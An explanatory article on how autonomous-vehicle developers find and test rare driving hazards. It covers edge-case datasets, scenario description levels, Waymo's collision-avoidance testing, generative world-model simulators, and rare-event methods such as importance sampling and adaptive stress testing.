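The best standard detector had an average recall of 12.8 percent on these objects, compared with 40.4 percent on its usual test data. The score is low partly because of strict rules about how closely the detector's box must match the real one. Under the loosest rule, it found 23.2 percent of the objects. These detectors are now several years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

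When images were selected from CODA's largest source, software discarded nearly 90 percent before people looked at the rest. It removed lidar points at ground level and anything that lay mostly in a region classified as road, building, wall, fence or pole. This filter sensibly excludes trees and houses beside the road, but it could also exclude a flooded street, a car wash's curtain, or the kinds of poles and gates that Waymo's cars hit.

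Waymo's own collection contains 4,021 driving segments of up to 20 seconds. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) selected them using rules for situations such as construction detours, cyclists losing control, animals and flooded roads, and used Google's Gemini model to search for rare objects. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers accepted 30 percent of that, leaving about 0.03 percent of the total.

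At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would record about 1,200 miles of such situations. They are rare, but far more common than something a car meets once in 10 million miles.

The dataset tests planning. People rated three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and a system scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one. At higher speeds, its path can deviate by up to 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds without lowering the score, and the limits are wider after five. Beyond those limits, the rating *s* falls to *s* × 0.1^(*d* − 1), where *d* is the larger deviation divided by its limit. At three seconds, a path 1.5 metres to the side of one rated 10 would score 3.2, although the final score for a scene can't fall below 4.

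The best published system in Xu and colleagues' 2025 comparison had an average score of 7.99. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.08. In October 2026, Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* reached 8.14 by adjusting how strongly a driving model's written reasoning influences its path. Scores are lower on the "Spotlight" scenes, which Waymo selected as especially challenging. The table compares four systems, including one from *NoRD* (2026).

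| System | All categories | Spotlight scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.54 | 6.67 |
| NoRD | 7.71 | 6.53 |
| RAP | 8.04 | 7.20 |
| DriveMA, smaller version | 8.06 | 7.25 |

A system could average 8.14 and still drive unacceptably in some scenes. For example, it could get the minimum score of 4 in a tenth of them and average 8.6 in the rest. The system also plans only one path from a recorded moment in this test, so it never has to deal with the results of following that path. In a separate simulator where systems did have to deal with the results, Seo and Joa's method completed 262 of 300 scenes without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, compared with 252 for the unmodified model. Each system ran each scene only once, so chance could account for some of that difference.

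The rules for selecting a dataset's scenarios affect which ones count as rare. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a set of 1,000 nine-second scenarios that includes road closures and accidents. It also includes ordinary night driving, which counts as rare because 88 percent of the dataset's recordings are from daytime. A good score on one such dataset may be a poor predictor of performance on another.

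### Crash records, scouting drives and emergency crews

Developers can also learn from events that their own cars never recorded. Crash databases mostly record human mistakes, so recall filings by other driverless companies are often more useful. After Zoox's recall over smoke, for instance, any rival could test its own cars in smoke before one of them encountered a fire.

Developers can scout a city before service begins by sending in cars with trained drivers. Ten cars driving 100 miles a day for two months would cover about 60,000 miles. Their chance of encountering an event that happens once in 10 million miles is only 0.6 percent. But a light-rail line, an oddly placed signal or a car wash that backs up onto the street is there every day, so a car that drives down that street will find it.

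Developers also discover local habits on scouting drives. Davidson and colleagues describe the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic just before it starts to move. It is illegal but common in Pittsburgh, and software based only on the traffic rules wouldn't predict it. A scouting drive in June will miss snow, Halloween and the first day of school, so developers need to go back at other times of year.

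Police and fire crews notice problems that a car's log may record as successes, such as a smooth stop that blocks the exit of a fire station. If a developer gives crews an easy way to report the time and place, it can find the matching log, which it might otherwise have had no reason to check, and search for similar stops.

### Hazards that raise no flag

Triggers catch only events that disturb the car or someone in it. The Zoox car that drove into smoke braked hard and needed remote guidance. Either event could have flagged the clip, but only after the car was in the smoke. The Waymo that circled a parking lot drove smoothly throughout, so its passenger's call to the support line was probably the clearest sign of a problem.

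It is worse when a car drives into danger with high confidence and comes through unharmed. Suppose a robotaxi crosses a flooded street without slowing down or requesting help, and nobody takes over. Two models trained on similar data may both classify the water as wet asphalt, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. If the water is shallow, the log looks like any other drive in the rain, and the next car may reach the same street when the water is deeper.

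Developers can catch some of these cases by analysing the recording again with better information. Tesla labelled its videos with the help of radar and large networks that were too slow to run in the car, and such a system can detect things that the car's own software missed. Software can also work backwards through a recording, as Cao and colleagues do to find the early part of an object's path, because the object is easier to identify once it is close. Comparing the result with what the car detected at the time would reveal a late detection even if the car never braked. Neither method helps if the later analysis misses the same things as the car's software.

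People can also review a random sample of clips that no trigger selected. Suppose they watch 10,000 clips of 20 seconds each, about 56 hours of video, and find no missed hazards. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to miles without a death, as many as 3 in 10,000 clips could still contain one. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week at an average of 25 mph produces about 29 million such clips, so the triggers could be missing more than 8,000 hazards a week. A random sample will reveal a hazard that the triggers miss often, but it is unlikely to catch one that comes up only a few times a year.

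## How is a rare situation turned into a repeatable test?

When a robotaxi brakes for mist outside a car wash, the log records only that event. Engineers can test new software on that recording, but the mist at the next car wash may be thicker or have a person standing in it. To test for the whole situation, they have to list what can vary, choose values they can reuse with every new software version, and decide in advance what the car should do.

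### Words, ranges and fixed values

PEGASUS was a German project in which carmakers, suppliers, certification bodies and research institutes set out to define standard test methods for automated driving, according to *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018). Its scenarios have three levels of detail: functional, logical and concrete.

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) explain in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* that a scenario has to be described at more than one level of detail. Experts looking for hazards need sentences they can discuss, engineers writing technical requirements need ranges of values, and a computer running a test needs an exact value for every parameter.

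A functional scenario describes a situation in words. Menzel and colleagues use the example of a car following a truck around a curve in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, such as lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle, with a range for each. It can also include the probability of each value and conditions the values must meet. For the car to be following the truck, for example, the truck must be further along the lane.

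A concrete scenario has one fixed value for each parameter. A parameter with a continuous range has infinitely many possible values, so engineers or search algorithms have to pick a manageable number of them. To turn a concrete scenario into a test case, engineers specify how they expect the car to behave and what equipment will run the test.

The levels are still in use at Waymo, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds on PEGASUS. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), the PEGASUS method follows the usual order of simulation, proving ground and real traffic.

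Menzel and colleagues derive functional scenarios from a fixed vocabulary that depends on the system's purpose. A motorway system needs terms for weather, while a parking-garage system may not. If a vocabulary for city streets has no term for a conveyor, combining its terms will never produce a car-wash scenario.

### The car wash at all three levels

A functional scenario for the car wash could read: "A driverless car approaches a conveyor wash beside the street. Spray drifts from the entrance, a cloth curtain hangs across it, and an attendant stands next to it." The scenario has two versions, depending on whether the car's route continues along the street or the car has come to be washed.

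The table gives a logical scenario and one concrete scenario for each version. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements at a real wash.

| Parameter | Logical range | Concrete: drive past | Concrete: enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance state | Open, closed, or open with a queue | Queue of four, the last car partly in the lane | Open, no queue |
| Curtain position | 0% (tied back) to 100% (across the whole opening) | 50% | 100% |
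| Spray density (share of laser light lost over 5 metres) | 0 to 90% | 40%, across the lane | 70%, in the tunnel |
| Attendant | Absent, waving cars in, or signalling stop | Waving in the queue | Waving the car in, then signalling stop at the end of the track |
| Conveyor speed | 0 to 0.3 metres per second | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Conveyor speed matters even when the driverless car is only passing the car wash, because it determines how often a wet car pulls out of the exit. At 0.2 metres per second, with cars spaced 8 metres apart front to front, one comes out every 40 seconds. The logical scenario also needs conditions that rule out impossible combinations, such as an attendant waving cars into a closed entrance.

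The car that should drive past passes the test if it:

- stays on its route and doesn't follow the attendant's wave, which is meant for the queue;
- touches nothing and stays at least 1 metre from the attendant;
- slows enough to stop within the distance it can see, without braking harder than 3 metres per second squared for the spray alone;
- gives way to any car leaving the wash;
- gets past the queue when the way is clear, or requests remote assistance within 60 seconds.

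The car that should enter passes if it:

- moves only when the attendant waves it in, and stops within half a metre of travel when the attendant signals stop;
- goes through the curtain without braking and puts its tyre in the guide track without climbing a rail;
- shifts to neutral and releases its brakes before the conveyor's first push;
- signals the wash to halt within one second if a dummy appears on the track ahead;
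- knows its position to within 1 metre at the exit, and has its brakes and collision avoidance working before it reaches the pavement.

A scenario needs an expected behaviour before it can be a test, because the attendant's wave should make one car move and have no effect on the other. A car that stops in the street and stays there also fails the criteria, though it would pass a test that checked only for collisions. The braking limit is harder to justify, because engineers who apply it to every white cloud may train a car to drive into smoke without braking hard.

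PEGASUS also sorts the contents of a scenario into six layers, which *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) lists as the road, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes, movable objects, the environment and digital information. In a car wash, the attendant and the queue are movable objects, and the spray is part of the environment. The conveyor doesn't clearly fit any layer because it is a road surface that moves. OpenDRIVE, a standard file format for road networks, describes road geometry, lanes and signals, so a test engineer would probably have to model the conveyor separately.

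The number of possible tests grows quickly as parameters are added, a problem engineers call parameter explosion. Four conveyor speeds, five spray densities, three curtain positions, three attendant signals and three entrance states give up to 540 combinations. Adding five approach speeds and five kinds of lighting brings the total to as many as 13,500.

### What each kind of test can show

In log replay, engineers run new software on recorded sensor data. Because the data is real, this is a good way to check whether the software now detects the smoke that a Zoox car drove into in June 2026. But the recording doesn't change in response to what the software does. If the new version brakes two seconds earlier, the camera footage still continues into the smoke, and the rest of the log no longer matches what the car would have encountered.

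In a closed-loop simulation, the software chooses an action, the simulator moves the car, other road users react, and the software receives the new scene. This can show whether a car that stops behind the car-wash queue ever gets past it. The simplest versions skip perception and give the planner a perfect list of objects. A car could then pass every test at the curtain even if its perception software would classify the curtain as a wall.

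To test perception as well, the simulator must produce sensor data, such as camera images and lidar points. It can calculate this data from a model of each sensor, derive it from a 3D reconstruction of a recorded street, or generate it with a neural network. The test can then show whether the software misses a pedestrian in spray, if the simulated spray affects the sensors much as real spray does.

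In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the car's real computer, and sometimes other parts, to the simulator. This can reveal timing faults that ordinary simulation misses. For example, foam might produce so many lidar echoes that the computer falls behind and sends the brake command late. These tests need special equipment and normally run no faster than real time, so developers can't run as many of them as ordinary simulations.

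On a closed course, engineers can flood a dip in the road, park a fire engine across two lanes or hang a wet curtain from a frame. Real water gets onto the lens, so nobody has to model it. But each run takes time to set up, and the props are imitations. Theatrical fog scatters light much as mist does, but it lacks the soot that makes smoke absorb light, so a car that handles the fog may still misjudge smoke from a burning building.

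### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how Waymo combined these methods in one testing programme. The programme tests how Waymo's cars respond when another road user does something surprising and a crash is likely unless the car brakes or swerves at once. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had already outlined it.

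Waymo's engineers began by combining types of road user, positions and manoeuvres, and discarded combinations that couldn't occur in the operational design domain (ODD) or couldn't lead to a conflict. They compared the rest with police crash records, which contain little detail about the seconds before a crash, and with video of crashes and near misses from ordinary drivers' cars. They added events from Waymo's own test driving.

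When Waymo prepared to expand from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its engineers kept the relevant Chandler test scenarios and looked for what was different in the new areas. They found eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and areas with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco. So they added scenarios such as a person breaking away from a crowd or jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

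Most of the simulations used sensor data that Waymo had recorded on a test track. The drivers first practised with only one participant moving at a time, and nobody was allowed to cross the marked lines. Waymo used mannequins where human participants would have been at risk. Engineers could later change the speed or position of another vehicle in the recording to create a near miss without anyone having to drive one. For scenes too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with light-rail trains, they simulated all the sensor data.

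#### The attentive human

The cars had to do at least as well as NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a human driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. No human manages that all the time, so the standard is stricter than average human driving.

The model's response time, based on recordings of real drivers, is *a* + *bt*, where *t* is the time a surprising event takes to develop. The model therefore responds faster to a car that swerves across suddenly than to one that drifts across. Waymo makes the test stricter by lowering *a*, and uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. At 30 mph, lowering *a* by a tenth of a second gives the model another 1.3 metres to brake.

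The model then tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. In reconstructions of fatal crashes that someone else had started, the model driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent.

Waymo sorts its scenarios into groups by type of conflict. Within each group, its software must have no more collisions, and no more events with a high risk of serious injury, than the driver model. A scenario in which the model always or never avoids a collision does little to show which driver is better. The engineers therefore vary the model's response time and add scenarios to a group until slower and faster versions have clearly different collision rates.

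#### Results and limits

For San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, about as many as the car-wash example alone would need. Nearly half involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criteria, but they don't publish the number of collisions for the software or the model.

They also checked the library against events from road testing. Waymo had simulated what might have happened if its test drivers had not taken over, and the team reviewed 419 of the resulting collisions in which another road user had caused the conflict. The library didn't cover 106 of them, or 25 percent. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the library didn't include. Kusano and colleagues stress that the library already covered most of the events. But it drew on crash records, near-miss videos and years of driving,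 so the number it missed suggests that planning alone leaves large gaps. The team added scenarios for the missing events.

One result shows why people have to review the scores. In simulation, a new software version had more collisions with pedestrians crossing in front of the car than the previous version. The old version had braked lightly and passed close by, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the version still met the criteria. That judgement may well have been right, but it rested on more than the collision count.

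The tests also leave out much of what has since gone wrong. The collision count excludes crashes in which the Waymo is hit from behind or while stationary, and the tests don't estimate the risk that a sudden stop creates for traffic behind. Rear impacts made up most of the serious crashes in Understanding AI's later review, although other drivers were usually responsible. Flooded streets and fire scenes don't fit the programme either, because it tests responses to another road user's surprising move. The human model includes a reaction time but doesn't represent the decision whether to drive into smoke.

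Waymo tests for other risks in other programmes, one of which replays large amounts of past driving with new software. By 2022 it was creating more of its new scenarios with simulated sensor data, and it had repeated the entire San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation in simulated light fog. Its newer generative simulator extends this work, but Waymo didn't say in its announcement whether it still uses the 2022 tests.

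### Scenes from generative world models

A generative world model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, and can then produce scenes that no car has recorded. Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, describe how their model works in a closed-loop test:

1. The model receives a starting image, a text prompt that sets the weather and lighting, and a simple map with lane lines, signs and a box for each road user.
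2. It generates up to about half a second of camera video.
3. The driving software processes the video and chooses a path.
4. The simulator moves the car along that path and updates the map.
5. The model generates the next frames from the new map, the prompt and its stored record of earlier frames.

The main alternative is to reconstruct a street from recordings. A reconstruction looks realistic near the original route but degrades as the car moves away from it, because the cameras never recorded the street from those positions. Basant and colleagues found that their generated video stayed much closer to real footage as the car moved away from the recorded route.

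#### Waymo

Waymo introduced its World Model on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). The model is adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and generates both camera images and lidar points (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the road layout or other road users' behaviour, or send the car in a recorded drive along a new route. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar.

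Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a T. rex costume, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, and a drive out of a raging fire. No caption mentions smoke as the hazard. The fire clip starts with the car already in danger, whereas the Zoox car needed to decide not to drive in.

Waymo calls the simulations hyper-realistic but gives no measurement of how closely the generated camera or lidar data matches data from real sensors. This is a particular concern for lidar, because Waymo says it transfers knowledge from two-dimensional video into lidar output, and video doesn't record how a laser pulse reflects off muddy water. Even when a simulation is based on dashcam footage of a real flood, the model has to estimate the lidar points.

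#### Wayve

The British developer Wayve has published three generations of its GAIA model. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) generated driving video from earlier video, text and driving actions. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to several cameras at once, with control over the car's motion, other road users, the weather and the road.

GAIA-3 followed in December 2025, with 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2. According to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025), it can create what-if versions of dangerous situations and show the same scene as cameras on a different vehicle would record it. Wayve says that early studies found simulated results closely matched real driving, and that the model cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests fivefold. James gives no figures for the match with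 real driving and mentions no flood, fire or smoke scenes. In DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the UK government, Wayve and the University of Warwick are studying whether safety evaluations can rely on such models.

#### NVIDIA

NVIDIA has published far more measurements. Its earlier *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) creates training data and can generate lidar points from camera images or a map. OmniDreams generates only camera video, but fast enough for driving software to respond in real time. NVIDIA's summary shows snow, night, wind and a mattress on a car's roof, but doesn't mention floods, fires or smoke.

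Basant and colleagues ran standard detection software on the generated video to check whether objects appeared in the positions marked on the map. The final model scored 0.40 for vehicles and 0.83 for lane lines, on scales where 1 is perfect. They list no score for the same software on the matching real footage, so it's unclear how much of the error comes from the generated images and how much from the detectors.

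They also measured Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real video and is lower when the two are more alike. Over a 20-second run, it rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. The team says quality remains decent even after minutes, but a two-and-a-half-minute conveyor ride is more than seven times as long as the runs they measured.

The most relevant experiment tested four driving systems in 501 scenes, using both OmniDreams and NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator. The systems ranked in the same order in both simulators by their rate of collisions and road departures. Basant and colleagues call this agreement direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world.

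That claim goes too far, because the experiment compared two simulators with each other and neither with a car on a road. It counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of its recorded route, where NuRec is most reliable. The probability of two simulators ranking four systems in the same order by chance is 1 in 24, but three of the systems were the same software with four, two and one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. Even a simulator that ranks systems correctly can be badly wrong about how often each one crashes.

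More realistic images may not produce better driving. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it an open question how much photorealistic generation improves planning and how much it just supplies extra data.

### How closely does simulation match the road?

The most direct check of a simulator is to run the same software through the same situation twice, once on a road or track and once in simulation. Raquel Urtasun, chief executive of the self-driving truck company Waabi, argues for this kind of paired test. She explains in *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) that matching averages can mislead. A truck might brake hard equally often in both settings, but for imaginary pedestrians in simulation and for scraps of tyre on the road, so an engineer who relied on the simulation would fix the wrong fault.

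Waabi rebuilds a real drive in its simulator, runs the same software there and measures how far apart the two paths are. It calculates a score as (1 − average relative distance) × 100, and reports 99.7 percent from its own measurements. Urtasun doesn't say what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, an average error of 0.3 percent over 500 metres would be 1.5 metres. That is small for a truck changing lanes on a freeway, as in most of Waabi's published examples, but it would put a tyre well outside a car wash's guide track. A high score on lane changes also doesn't show that the simulator is accurate in smoke.

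Waymo made a similar comparison in 2022. Before each launch, it repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software, using soft mannequins that the car could hit safely. The simulator passed if it produced at least as many collisions as the track and, in most runs, the simulated car was level with or ahead of the real one. A car that is further ahead at the same moment has usually braked later or less, so a simulator that passes tends to overstate the risk of a collision.

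But Waymo compared the total number of collisions, so the simulator could miss one real collision, produce two that never happened and still meet that criterion. Urtasun describes this problem with aggregates. The check also left out collisions with real vehicles because nobody could safely stage them.

Waymo measured repeatability separately by running the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, because the order in which software modules exchange messages can vary from run to run. In 95 percent of comparisons, the collision score changed by no more than 1.5 percent. To make the tests faster, the engineers left out the car's real computer and gave each module a fixed delay equal to its 95th-percentile running time on the road. That delay accounts for ordinary slowness but not for the rare overload that foam might cause.

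#### What the makers left out

A simulator can be repeatable and still be wrong in the same way every time. Suppose its developers model foam as a white cloud that blocks some of the lidar's light. Real foam also sticks to the lidar's window, slides down it and leaves a film. A car could pass all 13,500 versions of the car-wash scenario and then fail at the exit of a real wash, because none of the simulated runs included the film. Running more versions with the same foam model wouldn't reveal the problem.

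Engineers can sometimes use a simulator to discover unexpected effects of the properties they included. If they model a soap film and low sun separately, the simulator may show that the two together blind a camera. But it can't show that soap leaves a film if neither its equations nor its training data contain that fact.

Generative models have a less obvious version of this problem. They can reproduce effects that nobody programmed, such as headlight glare on a wet road, if their training videos include them. But they may show a convincing flood without simulating its physics. The OmniDreams map includes lane lines, signs and boxes for road users, but not water depth. If an engineer added a flood through the text prompt, the water would appear in the camera images. Unless the simulator also modelled the depth, the simulated car would keep its grip and drive through, and the driving software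 might even learn that flooded streets are safe.

Basant and colleagues had a related problem when they edited an unusual object into the starting image. The map had no box for the object, so the model received conflicting information and often produced visual errors. They reduced these errors by randomly removing boxes during extra training, which taught the model to keep an object moving plausibly without a box. That motion is still a guess, though, and the recordings the model learned from probably include few cars driving into deep water.

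To find a missing property, engineers have to compare the simulation with real foam, water or smoke. They could record a car's sensor data in a rented wash, recreate the run in simulation, and compare the number of lidar points, the distance at which the software detects a dummy, and when the car brakes. If the real car loses the dummy at 4 metres and the simulated one at 12, the engineers can look for what the simulation gets wrong or leaves out. A close match supports using the simulator for similar foam at similar speeds, but may not carry over to a wash that uses a different soap.

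## How can testing be aimed at the scenarios most likely to fail?

Even with an accurate simulator, most runs of a mature driving system end without incident, so engineers learn little from each one. Suppose they sample scenarios at random, each as often as it occurs in real traffic, and the system fails with probability *P* in each run. After *N* runs they expect *NP* failures, give or take about √(*NP*). The relative error in their estimate of *P* is therefore roughly 1/√(*NP*). Reducing that error to 10 percent takes about 100 failures, which means about 100 million runs if *P* is one in a million.

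In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) give the rule that estimating a failure probability *P* with a relative error of *ε* takes about 1/(*Pε*²) runs. At ten seconds a run, 100 million runs would occupy one computer for 32 years, or 1,000 computers for 12 days. A developer would have to repeat the runs for every new software version.

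Developers can do much better by choosing which scenarios to run. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sorts the methods for doing this by purpose. Falsification looks for any scenario that makes the system fail, most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable one, and failure probability estimation measures how often the system fails. All these methods treat the driving system as a black box. Engineers change the conditions, such as a pedestrian's movements or the noise in a sensor reading, and record what the system does.

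### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a failure probability. Engineers draw scenarios from a distribution *q* in which failures are far more common than in the real distribution *p*, then weight each failure to correct for the difference:

estimate of *P* = (1/*N*) Σ *F*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

*F*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails in scenario *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the scenario's probability in real driving divided by its probability in testing. A scenario that makes up one in 100,000 real encounters but one in 100 test runs gets a weight of 0.001. The weights make the estimate correct on average, because multiplying *q*(*x*) by the weight gives *p*(*x*). This works only if every scenario in which the system could fail has some chance of being tested.

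Suppose engineers find a *q* under which 10 percent of runs fail and every failure has the same weight. If the true failure probability is one in a million, that weight is 0.00001. The only uncertainty is in the share of runs that fail, which has a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1*N*)), or 3/√*N*, after *N* runs. Reducing that error to 10 percent takes 900 runs, compared with 100 million for random sampling.

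If *q* contained only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, every weight would equal *P*, and a single run would be enough to find *P*. But engineers would have to know *P* to construct that distribution, so in practice they can only approximate the distribution.

A bad choice of *q* can make the estimate badly wrong without warning. Suppose the one-in-a-million failure probability is split equally between hitting a vehicle that cuts in and hitting one hidden by spray. The engineers have thought mainly about cutting in, so under their *q*, cut-in failures occur in 10 percent of runs and spray failures in one run in a billion. In 900 runs, they'll see about 90 cut-in failures and almost certainly no spray failures. They'll report a failure probability of 0.5 per million, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10 percent.

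According to Corso and colleagues, large weights are a sign of a poor *q*. But all 90 weights in this example are small and equal, so checking for large weights wouldn't reveal a problem. If a spray failure did turn up, its weight would be 500, which alone would raise the estimate to about 56 percent. Corso and colleagues also suggest combining the result with ordinary random runs, but engineers would need about 2 million random runs to expect one spray failure.

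With multilevel splitting, engineers don't have to choose *q* by hand. They simulate ordinary traffic, keep the 10 percent of runs that came closest to a collision, make small random changes to them and repeat. If they reach a collision after six rounds, keeping a tenth of the runs each time, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In each round they only have to measure a probability of one in ten, which doesn't take many runs.

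### Searching for any failure

If engineers only want to find failures, they can turn the search into an optimisation problem. Suppose a wet car pulls out of a car wash as a robotaxi passes:

1. Engineers state the safety requirement precisely, often in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measurements over time. Here, the gap between the two cars must always be more than 0.5 metres.
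2. They choose what the search can vary, such as when the wet car pulls out, how hard it accelerates and how dense the spray is.
3. They score each run by how close it came to breaking the requirement. In this example, the score is the smallest gap minus 0.5 metres, so a negative score is a failure.
4. An optimisation algorithm uses the scores to choose new values, and the simulator runs them.
5. The search ends when it finds a failure or uses up its computing budget.

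The score makes safe runs useful, since a gap of 1 metre suggests a better place to search than a gap of 10 metres. But the search can get stuck where every small change widens the gap, even though a very different timing would cause a crash. Simulated annealing, one of the methods in the survey, sometimes accepts a worse score to escape.

The search may also find failures that engineers could have guessed. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The adversary learned to set dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and stopped it mid-drive. This failure matters if the car's ODD includes such fog, but an engineer would probably have tested for it anyway.

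Some algorithms deliberately favour extreme values. Las Vegas tree search does so on the assumption that extremes are more likely to cause failures. This is often sensible, but it could be slow to find a case like Koopman's example, in which a light haze makes perception fail.

### The likeliest path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable failure, whereas a falsification search may return a collision so improbable that no fleet will ever experience it. Researchers first applied adaptive stress testing to aircraft collision avoidance. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) argues that because engineers can't eliminate every failure in systems like self-driving cars, they need to know which failures are most likely. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) formally defines the problem as finding the most probable sequence of events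 that ends in a failure.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for likely failures in a simulation of a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. At each time step, an adversary chose the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. It lost more points the more unusual these choices were under a statistical model of pedestrians. If the run ended without a collision, it lost another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. This scoring trained the adversary to cause collisions through behaviour that was as ordinary as possible.

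Koren and colleagues compared two search methods, reinforcement learning and a tree search, in three versions of the scenario. Reinforcement learning found a more probable collision in every version. They write that it needed less than 1 percent as many simulator steps as the tree search in all three, but their figures show this for only two. In the other, it needed 43 percent as many.

Only one version revealed a fault that engineers could fix. The car ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, so it had very little time to brake for someone walking straight off the kerb. In the other two versions, the pedestrian was to blame because they had turned towards the car.

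*Adaptive Stress Testing* also describes a version of the method that finds failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer could use it to find situations that a car handles worse with new software than with the version it replaces.

#### Whose fault is a failure?

These searches often find collisions that the car couldn't reasonably have avoided. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues tried to exclude such collisions using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about safe distances and how a car must respond when the distance becomes unsafe. A collision counted as a success for the search only if the car had broken these rules beforehand.

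The car was not at fault in most of the collisions found with the original reward, but it had behaved improperly in every collision found with the new one, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor noise led the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping. The researchers also tried rewarding failures that differed from earlier ones, because the original search kept finding cases where a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

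O'Kelly and colleagues object that blame is subjective and that no set of rules can cover every exception. Their example is a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. They prefer to search for failures without considering blame and rank them by probability. But engineers still have to decide which failures to fix, and they can't tell from probability alone whether the car could have done better.

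Waymo's comparison with an attentive human driver is a better filter for choosing test scenarios than blame is, because it keeps collisions that someone else started but a good driver would have avoided. A filter based on blame might remove them.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Engineers can combine a learned adversary with importance sampling to get both a set of failures and an estimate of how often they happen.

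#### Interstate 80

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six vehicles on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California. They trained neural networks on recordings of real traffic to imitate human drivers, which gave them a distribution of ordinary behaviour. They then used the cross-entropy method to shift this distribution towards more dangerous behaviour. In each round, the software simulated a batch of runs, selected roughly the most dangerous 1 percent and made the next batch more like them.

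The team measured danger by time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept the same speed and direction. The resulting traffic boxed the car in and approached from behind 20 percent faster. It also caused many sideswipes, partly because the team measured time to collision from the car's centre, which made side impacts score as more dangerous than front or rear ones.

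The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. In one comparison using 100,000 runs for each method, it reduced the standard error of the estimate from about 32 per million to 15. But learning the distribution took another 500,000 runs. Random sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 12 per million, so the adversarial traffic didn't save any computing in that case. For a camera-based driving system, the learning took only 20,000 runs, and the method still outperformed random sampling for the rarest events.

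#### Highways, a roundabout and two test tracks

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger savings in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They had to deal with weights that become more uneven as a simulation gets longer or busier, because the weight of a run is the product of *p*/*q* for every vehicle's move at every time step. If that ratio is 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the weight is about 0.00003, but if it is 1.1, the weight is nearly 14,000. A few runs can then dominate the estimate.

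The team kept nearly all the traffic natural, so most ratios were exactly 1. A neural network controlled only the probability that the most critical nearby vehicle would make an adversarial move. To reduce the curse of rarity, the team trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible and discarded the rest, more than 99 percent of the time steps.

The table shows how many tests each approach needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent.

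| Experiment | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
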